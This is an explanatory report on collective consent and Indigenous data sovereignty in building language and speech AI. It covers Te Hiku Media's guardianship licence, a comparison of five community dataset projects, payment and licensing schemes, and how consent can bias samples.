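Some knowledge belongs to or concerns a group, so one member cannot rightfully share it alone. For example, a healer may know which plant her clan uses for fevers, and a man who uploads his family tree also publishes his cousins' ancestry. Collective consent is permission that a community gives through its own institutions, in addition to the permission of each participant.

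According to Kukutai's *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024), another reason for community control is that companies can draw conclusions about a whole group from the data of some of its members. If 300 members of a small church explain how they make decisions, a company can learn to influence the other 5,000, who never consented. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples upholds collective rights, but New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023) reports that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not elsewhere.

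The usual standard for such data is the CARE Principles for Indigenous data governance, which have no connection with the preference dataset of the same name. There are four:

- **Collective benefit.** The community should gain from the data, for example through a speech tool its schools can use.
- **Authority to control.** The community decides who may use the data and for what.
- **Responsibility.** Those who use the data must show how their work supports the community.
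- **Ethics.** The community's own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions throughout the life of the data.

The principles don't specify who speaks for a community. A council of elders may consist entirely of men, and emigrants may disagree with those who stayed. Collective consent can protect a woman whose cousin wants to publish their clan's rituals, but the same veto could prevent her from describing how the clan treats widows. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that participants discuss early which decisions need a consensus and which belong to each person. A sensible division would give the group authority over ceremonies and other shared knowledge, and let each person decide what to do with their own opinions.

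Indigenous groups also use labels to state their terms. Kukutai describes digital labels that a community can attach to material in public collections, such as the Library of Congress's 1890 wax cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America. The labels record where the material came from and how the community wants people to use it. They have no legal force, so they work only if researchers choose to follow them.

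### How Te Hiku Media's licence works

Te Hiku Media has gone further than labels by building its own platform for its archive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* explains that it did so because the large global platforms require users to sign over certain rights. Tribes in the far north set up the charity more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language, which the government had long suppressed. Hickey (2022) reports that an appeal to the community brought in 310 hours of speech with matching text in ten days. Te Hiku used such recordings to build a speech recogniser and a pronunciation app called Rongo.

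Te Hiku Media's licences rest on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after data for the community rather than owning it as a company owns a product. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other organisations' software use Te Hiku's language tools. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, while an organisation that sends in recordings remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

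Anyone who wants access to the tools must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, they may not use the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* adds that Te Hiku prioritises requests from Indigenous communities and those who support them. Context reports that Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

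People who practise their pronunciation in Rongo keep less control than organisations do. Under the app's licence, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the speech they share and may use it to improve its models, as long as the purpose fits Māori customs and the revival of the language. Te Hiku describes both licences as works in progress, so contributors have to trust it not to change the terms in ways they would dislike.

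Te Hiku does not publish all its data, because most Māori lack the resources to use public data, while large companies have plenty. Open release would therefore mainly help outsiders. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) states that the licence is meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the community that supplied the data.

The licence's main weakness is that it binds only those who sign it. OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori speech from the web without needing access to Te Hiku's tools. A licence can stop a company from obtaining an archive, but only a law or the company's own restraint can protect what is already public.

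### Five projects compared

Many projects call themselves community-based. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) proposes a scale that distinguishes them by who starts, designs and runs the project and who governs the data. At level 1, outsiders only consult the community. At level 2, members contribute data or feedback, at level 3 they run the daily work, and at level 4 they reshape the project's aims. At level 5, they start the project and govern it themselves.

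Five projects from different parts of the world show how much the answers vary:

| Project | Who started it | What contributors received | Who holds the data | Who can refuse a later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, many countries | A company's research laboratory | No pay | Open to anyone | Nobody |
| Swivuriso, South Africa | A university and its partners | Pay | Open to anyone | Nobody, in practice |
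| Puno Quechua, Peru | University researchers with local partners | Vouchers and certificates | Open to anyone | Nobody |
| Vavanagi, Papua New Guinea | A member of the community | Pay per sentence | The community | The community |
| Minority languages, Bangladesh | The government | Not reported | The government, open to anyone | Nobody so far |

The Aya dataset began at the research laboratory of the Canadian company Cohere. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or corrected requests and responses in their own languages, producing about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers could choose what to write, but the dataset's open licence gives Cohere's competitors the same right to use it as the volunteers' own schools.

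Swivuriso received a grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta, and it paid its speakers at rates that varied by language. Marivate and colleagues chose their licence for openness, but they acknowledge that standard licences often fail to protect local control or Indigenous knowledge.

*Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a language of about 465,000 people in southern Peru. The researchers worked with a local university and a community group, and volunteers recorded sentences about subjects such as farming and health. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the campaign. The recordings carry a CC0 dedication, which gives up all rights, so users do not have to name the contributors.

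Vavanagi collects translations from English into Hula, which about 10,000 people speak. It grew out of a WhatsApp group whose members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. Members in the cities, who often use Hula less and have more money, fund a pool that pays translators in the villages 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate, all 12,124 sentences would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. Olewale and colleagues place the project at level 5. But four reviewers, who also administer the WhatsApp group, approve the translations, and one administrator exports them, so community control depends on a handful of people. The records are also stored on Firebase, a Google service.

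The Bangladeshi project would be at about level 2. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes how a state agency recorded 77 speakers of 42 language varieties. The team held meetings to explain the work, obtained informed consent from all participants and let communities review the results. The agency then put the collection on a government website without access restrictions. Each entry includes the speaker's name, but deleting the names would do little to anonymise speakers of Rengmitcha, one of the recorded languages, which has about six speakers left, all over 60. Rashid leaves community control and the right to withdraw data to "future phases".

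These projects mainly gather speech and translations and don't ask people what they believe. A recording of the Hula word for a kettle is unlikely to harm anyone, but a record of someone's opinion on blasphemy could, so an open licence that suits word recordings may be wrong for opinions. There is little experience so far with community control of data on values.

### Payment and a share of control

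Some schemes try to return more to contributors. Karya, an Indian non-profit organisation, pays people to record and label data in Indian languages. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and passed on the proceeds to workers when it resold their data. Such royalties give contributors a continuing share of the income but no power to veto how their data is used, and a worker who needs the money is in a weak position to refuse a question about her religion.

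Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, lets groups that contribute a dataset choose its licence and terms. Groups can also choose to set no conditions, as Huaman and colleagues did when they released their recordings on the platform. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that open contribution does not by itself determine who governs the data or how others may later use it.

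New African licences set different terms for different users. Marivate and colleagues describe the Nwulite Obodo licence, which separates users in Africa and other developing countries from users elsewhere, who can be required to give something in return. The Esethu licence puts income from commercial users into more data and local jobs. The Esethu dataset that Marivate and colleagues list has 9 hours of speech from 8 people, compared with 3,000 hours in Swivuriso, so it is too early to say whether such income can pay for large-scale collection.

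The large laboratories also run their own programmes. In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written with the help of 261 Indian experts. In the same month Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, for which local organisations recruited and paid native speakers. Meta's researchers had already collected the Community Alignment preferences in five countries. These programmes pay people and ask their permission, which is an improvement on scraping. But the company still decides what to collect and build, and IndQA and Omnilingual ASR cover knowledge and speech, not values.

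### When consent distorts the sample

Even perfect consent can make a sample less representative, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose half of a population holds a certain view, and that 80% of those who hold it agree to take part, but only 40% of the others. Among 1,000 people, 400 holders and 200 others take part. The sample then shows

400 / (400 + 200) = 67%

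although the true figure is 50%. In general, if a share p of the population holds the view, and the participation rates are a for those who hold it and b for the rest, the sample shows

s = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose half of a population holds a view, and 40% of those people agree to take part in a survey but only 20% of everyone else does. The sample will then show 67% holding the view, and any other pair of participation rates with the same two-to-one ratio would give the same result. Weighting by age or region corrects this only as far as those traits explain who refuses. Weighting by the view itself would require knowing how many people hold it, which no census records.

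The consent procedure can widen the gap in representation. To prevent fraud, Swivuriso required identity documents and a facial check, which may deter people who distrust the authorities. It recruited largely through digital campaigns, community outreach and universities. About two-thirds of its clips come from people aged 18 to 29 and fewer than 1 in 200 from people over 60. Taking part can also endanger some people. Sheppard and colleagues point out that speakers who give a gender other than male or female reveal that they belong to a group that others may target.

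One remedy is to return to a random selection of those who refused, with a shorter questionnaire and an interviewer they trust. In the example, 100 of the 400 refusers hold the view, or 25%. If the follow-up finds this out, the combined estimate is

0.60 × 67% + 0.40 × 25% = 50%

But some people will refuse again, and they may be the most unusual. Pressing them further would undermine the consent the researcher set out to respect.

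Paying people more will persuade some who are short of time, but it will do less for those who are afraid, and it may tempt poor people to accept risks that richer ones decline. Better privacy deals with the fear more directly. A method called differential privacy adds random noise during the analysis or training so that no single person makes much difference to the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S, it guarantees that

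P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

With ε = 0.1, taking part makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The woman in western Kenya could therefore answer honestly with little fear that the published result would expose her, as long as she trusts whoever collects the answers. But the method does not protect her community, because it is designed to preserve what the data reveals about groups.

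Researchers can also let people choose how their data is used. Some people who would never let a company train on their words may let a university count their answers in a national percentage. A developer who needs local data only to set a target or test a model can use these percentages, and the university can recalculate them when someone withdraws. Training on stories and reasons requires people to share much more, so the sample will probably be narrower.

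If a whole community refuses to take part, no statistical adjustment can recover its data, and if the community is small, its absence will barely change the national figure.

### Refusal and its costs

Communities have good reasons to refuse to share their data, one being that others have repeatedly taken from them and given little back. Māori technologist Amber Craig, interviewed in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), compares data collection with the surveys that preceded the loss of Māori land. She expects companies to take Māori knowledge overseas and sell it back to Māori as a service. She and others at Papawai Marae, a communal meeting place, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it there.

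Data on values carries a further risk, because it shows what motivates people as well as what they think. A model trained on data about how devout young men in one district weigh honour against money could give them better advice, but it could also write more persuasive propaganda for them. A government could use the same data to guess who is likely to oppose it. Sheppard and colleagues cite attempts to build systems that claim to identify gay people, and the use of location data to target clinics for transgender patients. Restricting access to data reduces these dangers. Sheppard and colleagues mention Databrary, a library of videos of children's behaviour, which admits only researchers who have had ethics training and whose institutions have a review board. But such rules offer little protection once someone has published a model trained on the data.

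Cunningham and colleagues also defend a community's right not to be recorded. They use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which people prefer that a system not understand or record certain speech, for reasons of custom, privacy or resistance to surveillance. On this view, developers should not treat a model's inability to recite a secret initiation song as a gap to fill.

The opposite worry is that strict control will leave small communities out of technology they want. Most speakers of Puno Quechua cannot read or write it, because their schools teach in Spanish, so chatbots that depend on typing are of little use to them in their own language. Researchers used open data to build speech recognisers for Puno Quechua. The best one got 27% of the words wrong in recordings from radio and social media, compared with 24% for Meta's best model. It needs about 2 gigabytes of memory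 instead of 30, so it can run on ordinary computers. Some groups themselves prefer openness. Sheppard and colleagues describe a project in which people who stutter argued for the public release of their recordings.

Refusal also does not stop a model from producing text about a community. If its members keep their own accounts private, the model will still have what travellers, officials and missionaries wrote about them. A community might therefore choose to take part in a limited way. It could keep its data on its own server and answer queries from models under a licence like Te Hiku's, which would let the community end access at any time, although a company could keep the answers it had already received. Or it could refuse all training and agree only to examine a finished model, so that its members can correct what outsiders have said without handing over anything new.
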